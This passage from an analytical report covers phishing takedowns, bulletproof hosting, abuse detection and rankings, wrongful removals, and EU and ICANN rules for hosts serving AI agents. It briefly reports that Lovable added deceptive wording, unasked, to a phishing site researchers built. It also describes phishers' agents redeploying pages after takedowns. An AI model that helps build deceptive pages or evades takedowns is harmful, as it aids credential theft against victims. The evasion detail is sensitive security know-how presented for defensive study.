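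Group-IB describes the 700 as "pages" in one place and "unique domains" in another, and it doesn't say when it found the 10,000 earlier domains. If the two counts of pages are comparable, the action removed nearly all the activity. If the 700 are domains, the effect was smaller and may have been zero. Group-IB may also have searched less thoroughly in the month after the action than in the six months before it.

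Group-IB can still recognise the kit because every Outsider page loads a file called GetSyncSetting, which supplies instructions from the operator's server, such as whether to reject the victim's first card to get a second one. An Outsider customer could use Gemini to redesign the visible page, but the new version would presumably still need this file to work with the rest of the kit. A host that searched its customers' pages for requests for that file could find Outsider sites that look nothing alike.

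The new pages also suggest that someone is still running a server for them. Either the FBI missed some of the operator's servers, the operator rebuilt them, or customers have their own copies.

### Where the customers go

Even when a seizure ruins a phishing service, its customers can rent another. In early March 2026, companies and police seized 330 domains used by Tycoon 2FA, the service behind the fake Microsoft sign-in page in the Lovable campaign that Proofpoint described. SecurityWeek's *Tycoon 2FA Loses Phishing Kit Crown Amid Surge in Attacks* reports that Tycoon 2FA accounted for 62 percent of the phishing attempts Microsoft saw in 2025.

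Security companies disagree about the effect of the Tycoon2FA takedown. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* says activity fell to 25 percent of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then recovered fully. But Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing volume linked to Tycoon had fallen by 92 percent. CrowdStrike's figures cover its own customers soon after the seizure, while Microsoft's cover email over the following quarter. Tycoon may have recovered at first and declined later as its customers left. Microsoft also took part in the takedown, so it has a reason to present it as a success.

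Phishing from Tycoon can fall without victims receiving less phishing overall. *Threat Spotlight* (2026), from the email security vendor Barracuda, found more activity from established rivals such as Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy, and from newer kits. Several of these kits used tools that had belonged to Tycoon. New services also keep appearing. In October 2026, Microsoft and its partners disrupted a group of Chinese-language kits that criminals had used to send more than a billion messages in under ten months (Kapko, *Microsoft and partners disrupt vast Chinese-language phishing kit ecosystem*, 2026).

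Tycoon's own operators also found new hosts quickly. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* says that before the seizure, most of the activity Okta detected came from three companies' networks. New infrastructure began to appear within one or two days of the seizure. Only one of the three continued to host it, but four other companies, including some small providers, started hosting it.

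## Bulletproof hosting: providers that ignore abuse reports

A phishing operation that loses its hosts, as Tycoon did, can rent from a bulletproof host, a company that knowingly keeps criminal customers online and ignores or deflects abuse reports about them. Defenders therefore have to block the host's network, put pressure on its suppliers or pursue its owners. They must first identify the bulletproof hosts, which has become harder as these hosts have moved into the networks of ordinary companies.

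### What these hosts sell

The first bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. Such a network, called an autonomous system, has its own number and blocks of addresses, and connects to the rest of the internet through larger networks, its upstream providers. A late example was CyberBunker, which operated from a former NATO bunker in Germany until police raided it in September 2019. These hosts are easy to isolate because a blocklist can cover all their addresses at once and upstream providers can disconnect them.

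Many bulletproof hosts now rent servers from legitimate companies and resell them. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, tested how easily a criminal could do this. They applied to two hosting companies' reseller programmes using a false name and address and a working phone number. Within days they had a server from each, for $79 and $215 a month. One company checked the phone number by text message, and the other made a call that was mostly a sales pitch.

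The best inside view of the business comes from MaxiDed, a host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed more than seven years of its seized records. They checked the records for falsification against a two-year wiretap, archived copies of MaxiDed's web shop and data that police had subpoenaed from a payment company.

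MaxiDed was a marketplace for servers that belonged to 394 legitimate hosting companies, and it owned no network addresses itself. Fourteen outside merchants listed the servers and marked which kinds of abuse each one allowed, from pirated films to scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. When a customer ordered a server, the merchant rented it from the hosting company, and MaxiDed kept 20 percent of the sale.

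Providers charged little extra for permission to commit abuse. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month with permission and $95 without it, and the median virtual server cost $35 instead of $25. Riskier permissions cost more. Across both types of server, the median price was $50 for packages that allowed no abuse and $67 for those that allowed only milder kinds, such as file sharing. The median was about $108 where customers could run spam tools or counterfeit pharmacies, $164 where they could scan the internet, and $174 where they could send traffic with forged addresses.

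Customers got little protection for their money. They paid in advance, and MaxiDed gave no refunds when the real host shut a server down after complaints, which happened to about 19 percent of rentals. Customers planned for this by renting the riskiest servers for a median of 31 days, compared with 91 days for servers that came without permission for abuse. MaxiDed would restore some suspended servers for an "abuse fee", which was $300 in one case. Noroozian and colleagues consider "bulletproof" a misleading word for this kind of business because MaxiDed mainly sold permission and cheap replacements.

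MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the seven years but made only about $280,000 before paying for staff and offices. It would have made $680,000 if its owners had paid for the servers they used for their own file-sharing site. That site earned them $4.4 million, so MaxiDed may have been worth more to them as a source of servers than as a business.

MaxiDed offered more abuse-tolerant packages than it could sell, and customers bought only about a fifth of them. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers it sold, but its merchants could have switched to hundreds of others. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that cutting off suppliers would achieve little, but that even a small rise in operating costs might have made the business unsustainable. This evidence comes from one company, and other bulletproof hosts may be more profitable.

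### Finding them from outside

Bulletproof hosts with their own networks often lose an upstream provider and have to find another, so the routes to them change frequently. *ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) describes a system that looks for this behaviour. According to a summary from FORTH-ICS, a Greek research institute, the system detected up to 93 percent of known malicious networks and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015) reports that ASwatch caught about 72 percent of malicious networks over nearly three years, compared with 34 percent for BGP Ranking, an older system that relies on records of abuse.

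ASwatch can produce a list of networks to investigate, but it is too inaccurate for automatic blocking. If 100 of 10,000 networks were malicious, ASwatch at its best detection rate would flag 93 of them along with 495 legitimate networks, so only 16 percent of its alarms would be correct.

A method that looks for networks that often change upstream providers would probably have missed CyberBunker. Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021), in *CyberBunker 2.0*, examined routing tables that an internet registry had archived every eight hours from June 2013 until the raid, and found that CyberBunker's three blocks of addresses kept the same upstream providers throughout. They did find unusual traffic in six weeks of data from a large internet provider and an exchange point where networks connect. Much of CyberBunker's outgoing web traffic consisted of packets of 200 to 300 bytes, which were uncommon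 at two ordinary hosts and may have been commands to hijacked computers. They studied only one bulletproof host, so they could not tell whether others produce the same pattern.

Detecting bulletproof hosts that resell servers inside legitimate networks requires a different method. When a hosting company passes a block of addresses to a reseller, it may record the new holder in WHOIS. Alrwais and colleagues took 25 copies of these records between December 2015 and August 2016 and measured 14 features of how each holder used its block, including how quickly domains came and went and how many of the addresses were in use. They trained a classifier on 891 blocks that Spamhaus had listed as malicious and 818 blocks from large hosting companies.

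In tests on this labelled data, the classifier found 98 percent of the malicious blocks, and only 1.5 percent of its alarms were wrong. Across the internet, it flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks. But it recognised only a third of the blocks in hosting that the researchers had obtained from bulletproof sellers.

The classifier was also slow. It needed an average of 130 days of activity to flag a block, while the blocks that hosting companies withdrew from their customers had lasted an average of only 120 days. In three cases, the seller also moved the researchers to a new block after their old address appeared on a blocklist.

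MaxiDed's records showed another gap in this method. Noroozian and colleagues checked 220 servers that its merchants rented from 22 reputable hosting companies. WHOIS listed only the hosting company as the holder for 76 percent of them, and none of the WHOIS records mentioned MaxiDed. Most merchants seem to have rented servers as ordinary retail customers.

Blocklists also did not list most of the domains on MaxiDed's servers. Its customers used 3,573 domains in 2017, of which APWG's feed listed 23, Google Safe Browsing 71 and Spamhaus 696. Some of the domains were legitimate, so the lists would have caught a higher share of the malicious ones.

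### Why rankings mislead

Counting abuse by network seems a simple way to find bulletproof hosts. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* (2026) does this for May to July 2026. The Center records the network address of each phishing site when a blocklist adds it, groups related web addresses into a single attack, and assigns the attack to whichever network holds the address. It then adjusts for size:

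score = phishing attacks ÷ addresses in the network × 10,000

| Network | Addresses | Attacks | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | 1,389,312 | 380,272 | 2,737 |
| Aeza | 94,464 | 8,692 | 920 |
| Amazon (largest network) | 221,313,792 | 51,423 | 2.3 |
| Weebly | 2,048 | 16,114 | 78,682 |
| Neon Core Network | 768 | 9,243 | 120,352 |

Cloudflare accounts for the most attacks, about 26 percent of the total, and its score is three times that of Aeza, a Russian company under US sanctions for hosting ransomware and password-stealing malware. Much of this is because Cloudflare is a CDN, and an attack counts against it even when another company hosts the site. A bulletproof host can improve its score by having its customers use a CDN. Pages on workers.dev, which Cloudflare hosts itself, also count against it, and the table doesn't separate them from sites that only use its CDN.

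Dividing by the number of addresses helps little, because a CDN or website builder can serve thousands of customers from one address. This is why Weebly's score is 29 times Cloudflare's. To keep such results out of its ranking by score, the Center requires a network to have at least 50,000 addresses. That also excludes small networks such as Neon Core, whether or not they are bulletproof. MaxiDed would never have appeared because it had no addresses of its own, and phishing by MaxiDed's customers would have counted against the 394 companies that supplied the servers.

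According to the Cybercrime Information Center, Cloudflare's score rose by 384 percent, from 2,004 in the year to April 2025 to 9,698 in the year to April 2026. Its latest score of 2,737 covers only three months, so comparing it with the 2025 figure gives a misleading rise of 37 percent. The 384 percent rise exaggerates the growth in attacks, which increased by 157 percent, because Cloudflare's number of addresses fell by 47 percent. The rules for grouping web addresses into attacks may also have changed, since the Center adds rules as it encounters new cases.

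Scores can also change quickly. Cybersmart, a network registered in South Africa, had 25 attacks from February through April and 11,237 in the next three months. A single large campaign could explain the increase.

Comparing a host with similar hosts would be fairer. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, modelled the number of phishing domains at 45,358 hosting companies in 2015:

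log(expected phishing domains) = b₀ + b₁ log₁₀(addresses held) + b₂ log₁₀(addresses used for websites) + b₃ log₁₀(domains hosted) + b₄(share of domains on shared addresses)

These four measures of size and type of business explained 84 percent of the variation. The researchers then collected more details on 105 companies and matched them into pairs of similar hosts. Hosts that charged more had less phishing, and hosts with more popular websites had more phishing.

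The model could help identify hosts with far more abuse than their size predicts, but the excess could have several causes. Most phishing in 2015 was on hacked websites, so the results may not carry over to pages that agents publish on free subdomains. The model explains much of the variation across thousands of ordinary hosts, but a few other hosts could still be criminal.

### What sanctions and seizures achieved

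Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) recounts that the US sanctioned Aeza on 1 July 2025. US sanctions generally prohibit US companies from doing business with the target. Aeza hosted about 213 phishing attacks from February to April 2026 (a phishing score of 22.8) and 8,692 in the following three months, according to the Cybercrime Information Center. Its network had kept about the same number of addresses, so a year after the sanctions it was still online and phishers were using it heavily.

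Media Land belongs to Alexander Volosovik, a Russian operator known as yalishanda. The US, UK and Australia sanctioned the company in November 2025. His hosting service apparently kept running until late April 2026, when customers complained that it had been down for days. A Russian court record from the same month shows that Volosovik was under house arrest in a financial fraud case, which may explain the outage better than the sanctions do.

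Intel 471 tracked 2,240 domains that were using the service in April. By June, 801 were inactive and 1,156 still pointed to Volosovik's known servers. The other 283 had apparently moved, some perhaps to Volosovik servers that Intel 471 hadn't identified. The disruption may not account for all 801 inactive domains, since phishing domains often disappear within weeks anyway and there was no comparison group. New sellers with apparent links to the old service began advertising replacements in the same months.

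Stark Industries, a host that appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, changed its name in response to the European Union's May 2025 sanctions on its owners. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that its assets moved to other companies controlled by its original hosting providers. In May 2026 Dutch investigators raided what a company blog, NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough*, describes as Stark under another name. They seized 800 servers and arrested two people, according to NameOcean's *When Hosting Infrastructure Becomes a Weapon* (2026). A host can get around sanctions by changing its name, but seizing its servers at least stops whatever was running on them.

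OmegaTech's rise shows how quickly a new network can replace an old one. It registered a company record in January 2026 and was soon announcing 5,120 addresses, all previously used by other networks. Twelve of its 20 address blocks had passed through a network that someone had registered in the name of an unsuspecting German company. ConnectWise's *OmegaTech* cautions that this history doesn't prove common ownership. In the incidents that ConnectWise reviewed from January to June, OmegaTech accounted for 0.55 percent of the addresses but appeared in 14.25 percent of the incidents.

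In October 2026 the FBI seized virtualine.net, the sales website of Virtualine, a bulletproof host that also operated as Omegatech. The host boasted on a hacking forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists" (Martin 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). It had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to bulletproof hosts that researchers tracked in 2026, according to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko 2026). Losing the domain makes it harder for Virtualine to find customers, but does not by itself disconnect the servers that existing customers rent.

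Governments could do more by pressing the companies that supply these hosts. FUNNULL bought thousands of domains after the US sanctioned it, some from US registrars, so even suppliers already bound by the law may not check their customers. MaxiDed's thin profits suggest that raising the cost of servers and payments could hurt such a host. But MaxiDed had begun moving its customers from PayPal to cryptocurrency well before the police arrived, which made its payments harder to block.

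### Telling a careless host from a complicit one

If an agentic host leaves phishing pages online, it may have too few staff, poor software or an owner who profits from crime. Outsiders can't tell which from the number of pages, but they could learn more by sending the host good evidence of abuse and seeing how it responds.

| Test | Likely result at a careless host | Likely result at a complicit host |
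| --- | --- | --- |
| Report phishing pages with full evidence, from several senders | It removes some of them, often late | It removes none, or restores them later |
| Watch where a reported site goes | The site stays where it was or leaves the host | The site moves to a new address at the same host |
| Read its advertisements and ask its sales staff | It forbids abuse and declines the business | It sells permission, perhaps only in private |
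| Follow the company for several months | Its record improves after public criticism | It changes its name or moves its addresses |

Ignored reports alone are weak evidence that a host is bulletproof. If a host removes none of 20 well-documented phishing pages, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it removes fewer than 14 percent of such pages. But SharePoint removed only 7.6 percent in the test of free website builders, and a service with that removal rate would leave all 20 pages up about one time in five. Microsoft doesn't sell permission to phish, so it would be wrong to call SharePoint bulletproof.

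Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counts servers that control hijacked computers, listing new ones in one table and those still active in another. According to Spamhaus, many new servers suggest that a host checks its customers poorly, and many active ones suggest that it is not acting on abuse reports. DigitalOcean, a large ordinary host, had 1,017 new servers and 77 active ones in the first half of 2026. Stark Industries had 931 new servers but too few active ones to make the top 20, which means fewer than 14.

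A test based on active servers would therefore make Stark look more responsible than DigitalOcean. But a short uptime doesn't prove that the host acted. Criminals may abandon a server at Stark once it is on a blocklist, particularly because Spamhaus advises network operators to block Stark's whole network.

The strongest evidence of complicity is that a host helps a customer it knows to be a criminal. MaxiDed's staff reinstalled a server for a customer who admitted using it to control hijacked computers. They also told a researcher posing as a buyer of malware hosting that they allowed some uses they didn't list publicly. An outsider can get this kind of evidence only by becoming a customer, which raises legal and ethical problems that sending abuse reports does not. Alrwais and colleagues got their university's approval first, and asked for free trials where they could to avoid funding criminals.

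Agentic hosting makes some of this testing easier. With a brand's permission, a researcher's agent could publish harmless imitations of its login page, report them and record how long each stayed up. After a removal, the agent could upload the same files from the same account. A host that accepts them again probably isn't comparing new pages with those it has removed. That is careless, but it doesn't prove complicity. The test should use permanent accounts, because automatic deletion of temporary ones would make any host look responsive.

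### Whether strict platforms would drive agents there

If Cloudflare, Vercel and Netlify all became stricter, some criminals might send their agents to bulletproof hosts instead. Automating the orders wouldn't be very hard. Intel 471 describes one seller who takes orders for servers and domains through a Telegram bot and another who plans to register domains through an API. Silent Push, a security company, expects criminals to automate more of their infrastructure with AI. An agent could use a bulletproof host with no person involved if the host accepted cryptocurrency through an API.

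The phisher would lose a lot by moving to a bulletproof host, starting with free hosting. One of the new sellers charges $80 per domain for a service that hides the real server by constantly changing the address the domain points to. If each victim brings in $10, as assumed earlier, the phisher needs eight victims to recover that cost, whereas a temporary Cloudflare account costs almost nothing.

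The phisher would also lose the trusted address that comes with a platform such as workers.dev. ConnectWise says companies that have no business with OmegaTech's network can reasonably block all of it. Blocking all of Cloudflare would cut them off from millions of legitimate websites.

A phishing page on a bulletproof host could stay up longer, but this adds little in an average attack, because the victims all arrive within about a day. Longer uptime is worth much more for the server that collects the passwords, since one server can support hundreds of short-lived pages. A phisher therefore has reason to use agents to put pages on free platforms and to keep the collection server on a bulletproof host. RaccoonO365 already had a similar arrangement, with scripts on Cloudflare in front of hidden servers.

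The movement of Volosovik's customers also suggests that criminals like ordinary platforms. Of the 283 domains that left the known servers, 84 went to Cloudflare, more than to any other company, and others went to Amazon, DigitalOcean and Vercel. Some of the 84 may only use Cloudflare as a CDN in front of another bulletproof host, so the number hosted there could be smaller.

If only one platform becomes stricter, its phishers will probably move to another free platform before paying for a bulletproof host. If all the large platforms do, the phishers who remain in business will have to pay for hosting and use addresses that are easier to block.

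## Mistaken removals, appeals and the legal duties of hosts

A platform that removes malicious applications faster will also remove more legitimate ones by mistake. In December 2024, reports about a single page took all of itch.io, a marketplace for independent video games, offline overnight.

Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) gives itch.io founder Leaf Corcoran's account of the outage. A user had made a fan page for Funko Fusion, a video game based on Funko's toys, with screenshots and links to the official site. BrandShield, which uses AI to find misuse of its clients' brands, reported the page for "fraud and phishing" to itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname. Corcoran removed the page, disabled the user's account and replied to both companies. Linode closed the case. Five or six days after the reports,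 the domain stopped working.

The registrar's owner later told Corcoran that his reply had never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*. Corcoran suspects that the registrar's system automatically suspends a domain if a report stays open for some number of days.

Funko and BrandShield say they asked for only one page to be removed, which Funko describes as an imitation of the game's development website. Corcoran thinks BrandShield reported a trademark complaint as phishing to get faster action. OECD's *AI Error Causes Itch.io Domain Takedown* (2024) records the case as an AI system's false positive, but the AI's mistake alone would not have taken the site down. The registrar suspended the domain because it had not received a reply, although checking the reported address should have shown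 that the page was gone.

An agentic host could come close to the same mistake by suspending a developer's whole account over one page.

### Automated copyright notices

Copyright law provides the most detailed evidence on how often automated reports are wrong. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host avoids liability for its customers' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a notice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them to Google's web search. Legal researchers checked the sample by hand.

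All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems, and nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. One request in 25 targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. Another 15 percent may not have identified the work or the material clearly enough.

People also made many mistakes. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly sent by individuals and small businesses on their own behalf, 70 percent raised serious questions about their validity. One person had sent 53 percent of the requests, all of them probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the share falls to about 36 percent.

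These figures don't give an error rate for phishing reports. A questionable notice may still be correct. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also points out that the 30 percent applies only to notices in one archive, most of which went to Google. Copyright disputes can depend on difficult legal questions, while a host can often test whether a page steals passwords.

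When a host removes someone's material after a complaint, that person can send a counter-notice, and the host may restore the material if the complainant doesn't sue. Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders, and only one reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Some large services that handled thousands of notices received none. Users feared being sued, and a counter-notice gives the complainant their name and address. Some services removed material within minutes, but the law makes them wait at least 10 days after a counter-notice before restoring it.

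One copyright holder sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from its own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that knew it wouldn't sue them there. At the sample's mismatch rate of one in 25, about 360 of its notices would have been wrong. A host therefore can't assume its removals are accurate because it receives few appeals, and many of the appeals it receives may come from criminals.

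The law also makes it safer for a host to remove material than to leave it up. A court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while someone who sends a false notice owes only the damages the victim can prove. One service described rejecting a doubtful notice as "betting the company".

### Honest applications that someone has broken into

A host can also correctly identify a page as harmful but wrongly conclude that the customer is malicious. This may happen often with applications built by AI agents, because so many of them are insecure. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (June 2026), Deng, Fan and Meng collected 9,041 public projects that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely. They then randomly chose 200 web applications that were online, searched their code with several AI auditors and tried harmless attacks on the live sites. Two of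 the researchers reviewed each remaining flaw and kept only those that both considered exploitable.

The researchers found 1,186 vulnerabilities in the 200 applications, and 182 of the applications (91 percent) had at least one. They rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. The most common kind, found in 64 percent of applications, let people reach data or functions they should not have had access to. One application's login code did not check passwords and contained a note to add the check later.

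The study's findings mean that an honest owner's application can easily end up serving someone else's phishing page. They don't show that AI writes less secure applications than people do, because the researchers did not audit human-written ones in the same way. They also don't show how many of the 182 applications intruders had entered.

Deleting an application that an intruder has compromised punishes its owner and may destroy customer records that exist nowhere else. It also doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in, because the owner's coding agent still has the source code and can put the same application back online in a minute. The host can instead block the harmful page, keep the data, cancel any API tokens the intruder may have stolen, and tell the owner how the intruder got in.

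A coding agent can make the repair, but someone should check the whole application afterwards. Deng and colleagues traced 110 of the vulnerabilities to agents that had made a security change in one place and missed other places that needed it. In one application, the agent added an access check to new functions but left 11 older ones without it.

The host first has to recognise that the customer is a victim. A vulnerability is weak evidence of this, since nearly all of these applications have one. Comparing the harmful page with the code the customer deployed is more informative. If the page isn't in that code, an intruder probably added it. If it arrived in a new deployment, the host can check whether the API token was used from an unfamiliar network.

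### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has the most detailed rules on how hosts must handle removals. It covers services offered to people in the EU, and a company without an office there must appoint a legal representative. The Act distinguishes hosting services, which store information for their customers, from online platforms, which also distribute it to the public. Social networks count as platforms, but web hosting and cloud services that only provide the infrastructure for someone else's site do not.

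Cloudflare, Vercel and Netlify are therefore probably plain hosts when they run customers' applications. Lovable is harder to classify because it has let users copy one another's public projects, which is closer to what a platform does.

| Duty under the act | Plain host | Online platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept electronic notices from anyone and tell the sender the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Give the affected customer a statement of reasons | Yes, if it has contact details | Yes, if it has contact details |
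| Publish a yearly report on removals, including the possible error rate of automated tools | Yes, unless small | Yes, unless small |
| Handle complaints free of charge for at least six months | No | Yes, unless small |
| Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | No | Yes, unless small |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers | No | Yes, unless small |
| Suspend repeat offenders, and people who repeatedly send unfounded notices | No | Yes, unless small |

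A small company has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give the content's exact URL and the sender's name and email address, and include a statement of good faith. If a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis, the notice counts as knowledge, and the host must act quickly to keep its protection from liability. A bank login page on a domain unrelated to the bank would usually meet that test, but a fan page that may infringe a trademark might not.

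The statement of reasons must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the customer broke, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. The host must send it by the day the restriction begins, so the host can hide a page first and explain immediately afterwards. The host does not have to send one for deceptive high-volume commercial content, an exception that might cover some phishing campaigns.

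Only platforms have to offer an internal appeal. A customer of any other host can go to court or use whatever appeal the host chooses to provide. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and can't leave them entirely to software. Outside dispute bodies normally have up to 90 days to decide and can't impose a binding settlement, so they are of little use to someone whose application is offline.

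Trusted flaggers are organisations whose notices platforms must handle first, though plain hosts have no legal duty to do so. *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that national authorities had appointed 90 of them in 22 member states by 6 November. They include consumer organisations and private anti-piracy firms. If a flagger sends many inaccurate notices, platforms must tell the authority that appointed it, which can suspend or withdraw its status. The European Commission was still consulting on guidelines for the scheme in July, according to *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission on the DSA* (York, 2026).

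Outsiders can also learn less about removals by plain hosts, which publish only the yearly report. Platforms submit their statements of reasons to a public database, though *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that studies have found large differences in what they submit.

According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), the act defines a customer, or "recipient of the service", as a natural or legal person. An AI agent can't be either, so any rights belong to whoever is using it. The act requires marketplaces to collect a trader's name, identity document and payment details, but it doesn't require a plain host to find out who is using an agent. A service doesn't lose its protection merely because it makes users impossible to identify.

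For an unclaimed temporary account, Cloudflare would still have to act on notices, but it would owe nobody a statement of reasons because it has no contact details. It would rarely have to tell the police, because the duty to report suspected crimes covers only those that threaten someone's life or safety.

The act protects a hosting company from liability for information that its customer provides, but not for information that the company provides. It predates AI site builders and doesn't settle whether the customer or the company provided the deceptive wording that Lovable added, unasked, to the phishing site Proofpoint's researchers built.

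### ICANN's contract terms

Registrars and registries have separate duties under their ICANN contracts, which changed on 5 April 2024. A registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or a few other kinds of abuse must now act promptly to stop or disrupt the abuse. A registry must at least pass the evidence to the registrar or act itself. Registrars must accept reports without requiring a login and give each reporter a dated receipt.

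ICANN sets no deadline, because it expects the registrar to weigh the harm from the abuse against the damage that suspension would cause. Its advisory encourages registrars to look for abuse themselves but doesn't require it. The advisory describes in detail the receipt sent to the person who reports abuse, but mentions no appeal for the domain's owner. ICANN (2024) reported that its enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 domains and disable 328 phishing sites in the first two months.

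These terms cover generic endings such as .com but not country endings, so they would not have applied to itch.io, because .io is the country code of the British Indian Ocean Territory. In ICANN's car dealership example, the registrar asks the owner to remove the page. Corcoran had already removed the page on itch.io by the time the domain went down.

If an agent buys a domain through Stripe Projects, ICANN's terms require the registrar to keep contact details for the owner, though the name may be stolen. A page at a workers.dev address has no such record because Cloudflare owns the domain, so ICANN's terms do not help identify the person behind a temporary account.

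### US proposals to identify cloud customers

In January 2021 the US president ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, and the department published a proposal in January 2024. Providers would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment source and network addresses, and verify the customer's identity. They would also need some information from their other customers, to establish that those customers were not foreign.

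The proposal covered services on which customers can run their own software, including free and trial versions. Cloudflare's temporary accounts might well fit that description. If so, they could not continue in their present form under the proposal, because Cloudflare doesn't ask who is opening them. A host using Stripe Projects would have some of the required details but would need to know what Stripe had checked.

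The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Cloudflare introduced accounts without names in June 2026, which suggests that no such duty applied to it then. If the department adopted the rule, an honest developer's agent would need a person's details before its first test deployment, but a criminal could still supply someone else's details.

### Hiding a page before or after checking it

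A host that finds a suspicious page can hide it and then check, or check first and leave the page up in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability that the page is malicious, *v* the harm that a phishing page does in an hour, and *h* the harm to an honest customer from an hour offline. If the check takes *T* hours, hiding first costs (1 − *p*) × *h* × *T* on average, and checking first costs *p* × *v* × *T*. *T* cancels out, so hiding first does less harm when

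*v* ÷ *h* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The right-hand side depends on how the host learned of the page. The shares below come from the earlier examples of a scanner checking every deployment, and from the 69 percent of phishing reports that Cloudflare acted on in late 2025.

| Source of the suspicion | Share malicious | Hide first if *v* ÷ *h* is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner with a 1% false alarm rate | 8.7% | 10.5 |
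| Scanner with a 0.1% false alarm rate | 48.7% | 1.05 |
| Report from outside | 69% | 0.45 |
| Scanner with a 0.01% false alarm rate | 90.5% | 0.11 |

For a page that went up ten minutes ago and has no regular visitors, *h* is close to zero, so the host should hide it even if the scanner is inaccurate. For an established application with thousands of users, *h* may be far larger than *v*, so the host should check it before hiding it. Suspending a whole account or domain raises *h* and may not protect more victims.

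The delay cancels out of the threshold only if phishing keeps doing harm until the check ends. The attacks that Oest and colleagues studied stopped drawing victims about 12 hours after detection on average, while Cloudflare took a median of 154 hours to handle the hosting reports it didn't automate. With these times, the threshold for a reported page rises from 0.45 to about 5.8, because an honest customer would be offline for 154 hours to prevent at most 12 hours of phishing.

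A host that hides pages before reviewing them therefore needs to review them quickly, without waiting for customers to appeal, since few do. It could automatically restore a page if nobody had confirmed the abuse within, say, 12 hours. That would keep honest customers' pages from staying hidden when a case is forgotten, but a phisher could wait out the 12 hours and then send new messages, so the host would need to scan the page again before restoring it.

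Hiding a page is much easier to undo than deleting it. The host can put a warning in front of the page while keeping the files, database and domain intact, so an honest developer whose page is hidden by mistake loses some hours of service instead of the application.

### Reaching the person behind an agent's account

Someone can appeal only if they learn that the host has acted. When a person opens an account themselves, the host can email them. With Stripe Projects, Cloudflare also has an email address, but it may have created the account automatically, so the user may not know the account exists. An unexpected message from Cloudflare that mentions phishing and contains a link would look a lot like a phishing attempt. Sending the notice through Stripe as well would help, because the user has knowingly signed in there.

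When a site builder receives a notice about an account it created, it knows which of its users asked for the page and can forward the notice if it has a process for doing so.

With an unclaimed temporary account, the host can reach only the agent. Whenever the agent uses its API token, the host could return a machine-readable notice to explain that it has hidden the page and why, and to ask the agent to tell its user. Agents work by trial and error, so one that receives only a general error message may open another temporary account and deploy the same page again. To the host, this would look just like a criminal evading a takedown, even if the user were a developer testing a password manager.

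If a host reveals in a removal notice which feature of the page triggered its scanner, a phisher's agent can change that feature and try again. The host could instead say that the page imitates a particular bank's login, which is enough for an honest developer to understand the problem. EU law allows a notice this brief when the host has no contact details for the customer, but a customer whose email address it knows is entitled to the facts behind the decision.

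A criminal's agent could also appeal every removal at almost no cost. A host could require a person to claim the account before appealing, which would give the host at least an email address and a login to examine. The host should stop the 60-minute countdown when it hides a page, because Cloudflare's automatic deletion would otherwise erase the evidence before anyone could review the appeal. Most honest developers would deploy a corrected test page instead of appealing.

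The hardest person to reach is a developer whose agent published a page without telling them and then finished its work. The claim link may be only in the agent's log, and nobody is using the API token any more. The host can still put a removal notice at the page's public address, with a way to object, and keep it there after the account expires. A developer who later found the address in the log, or a victim who went back to the page, would then learn what had happened.
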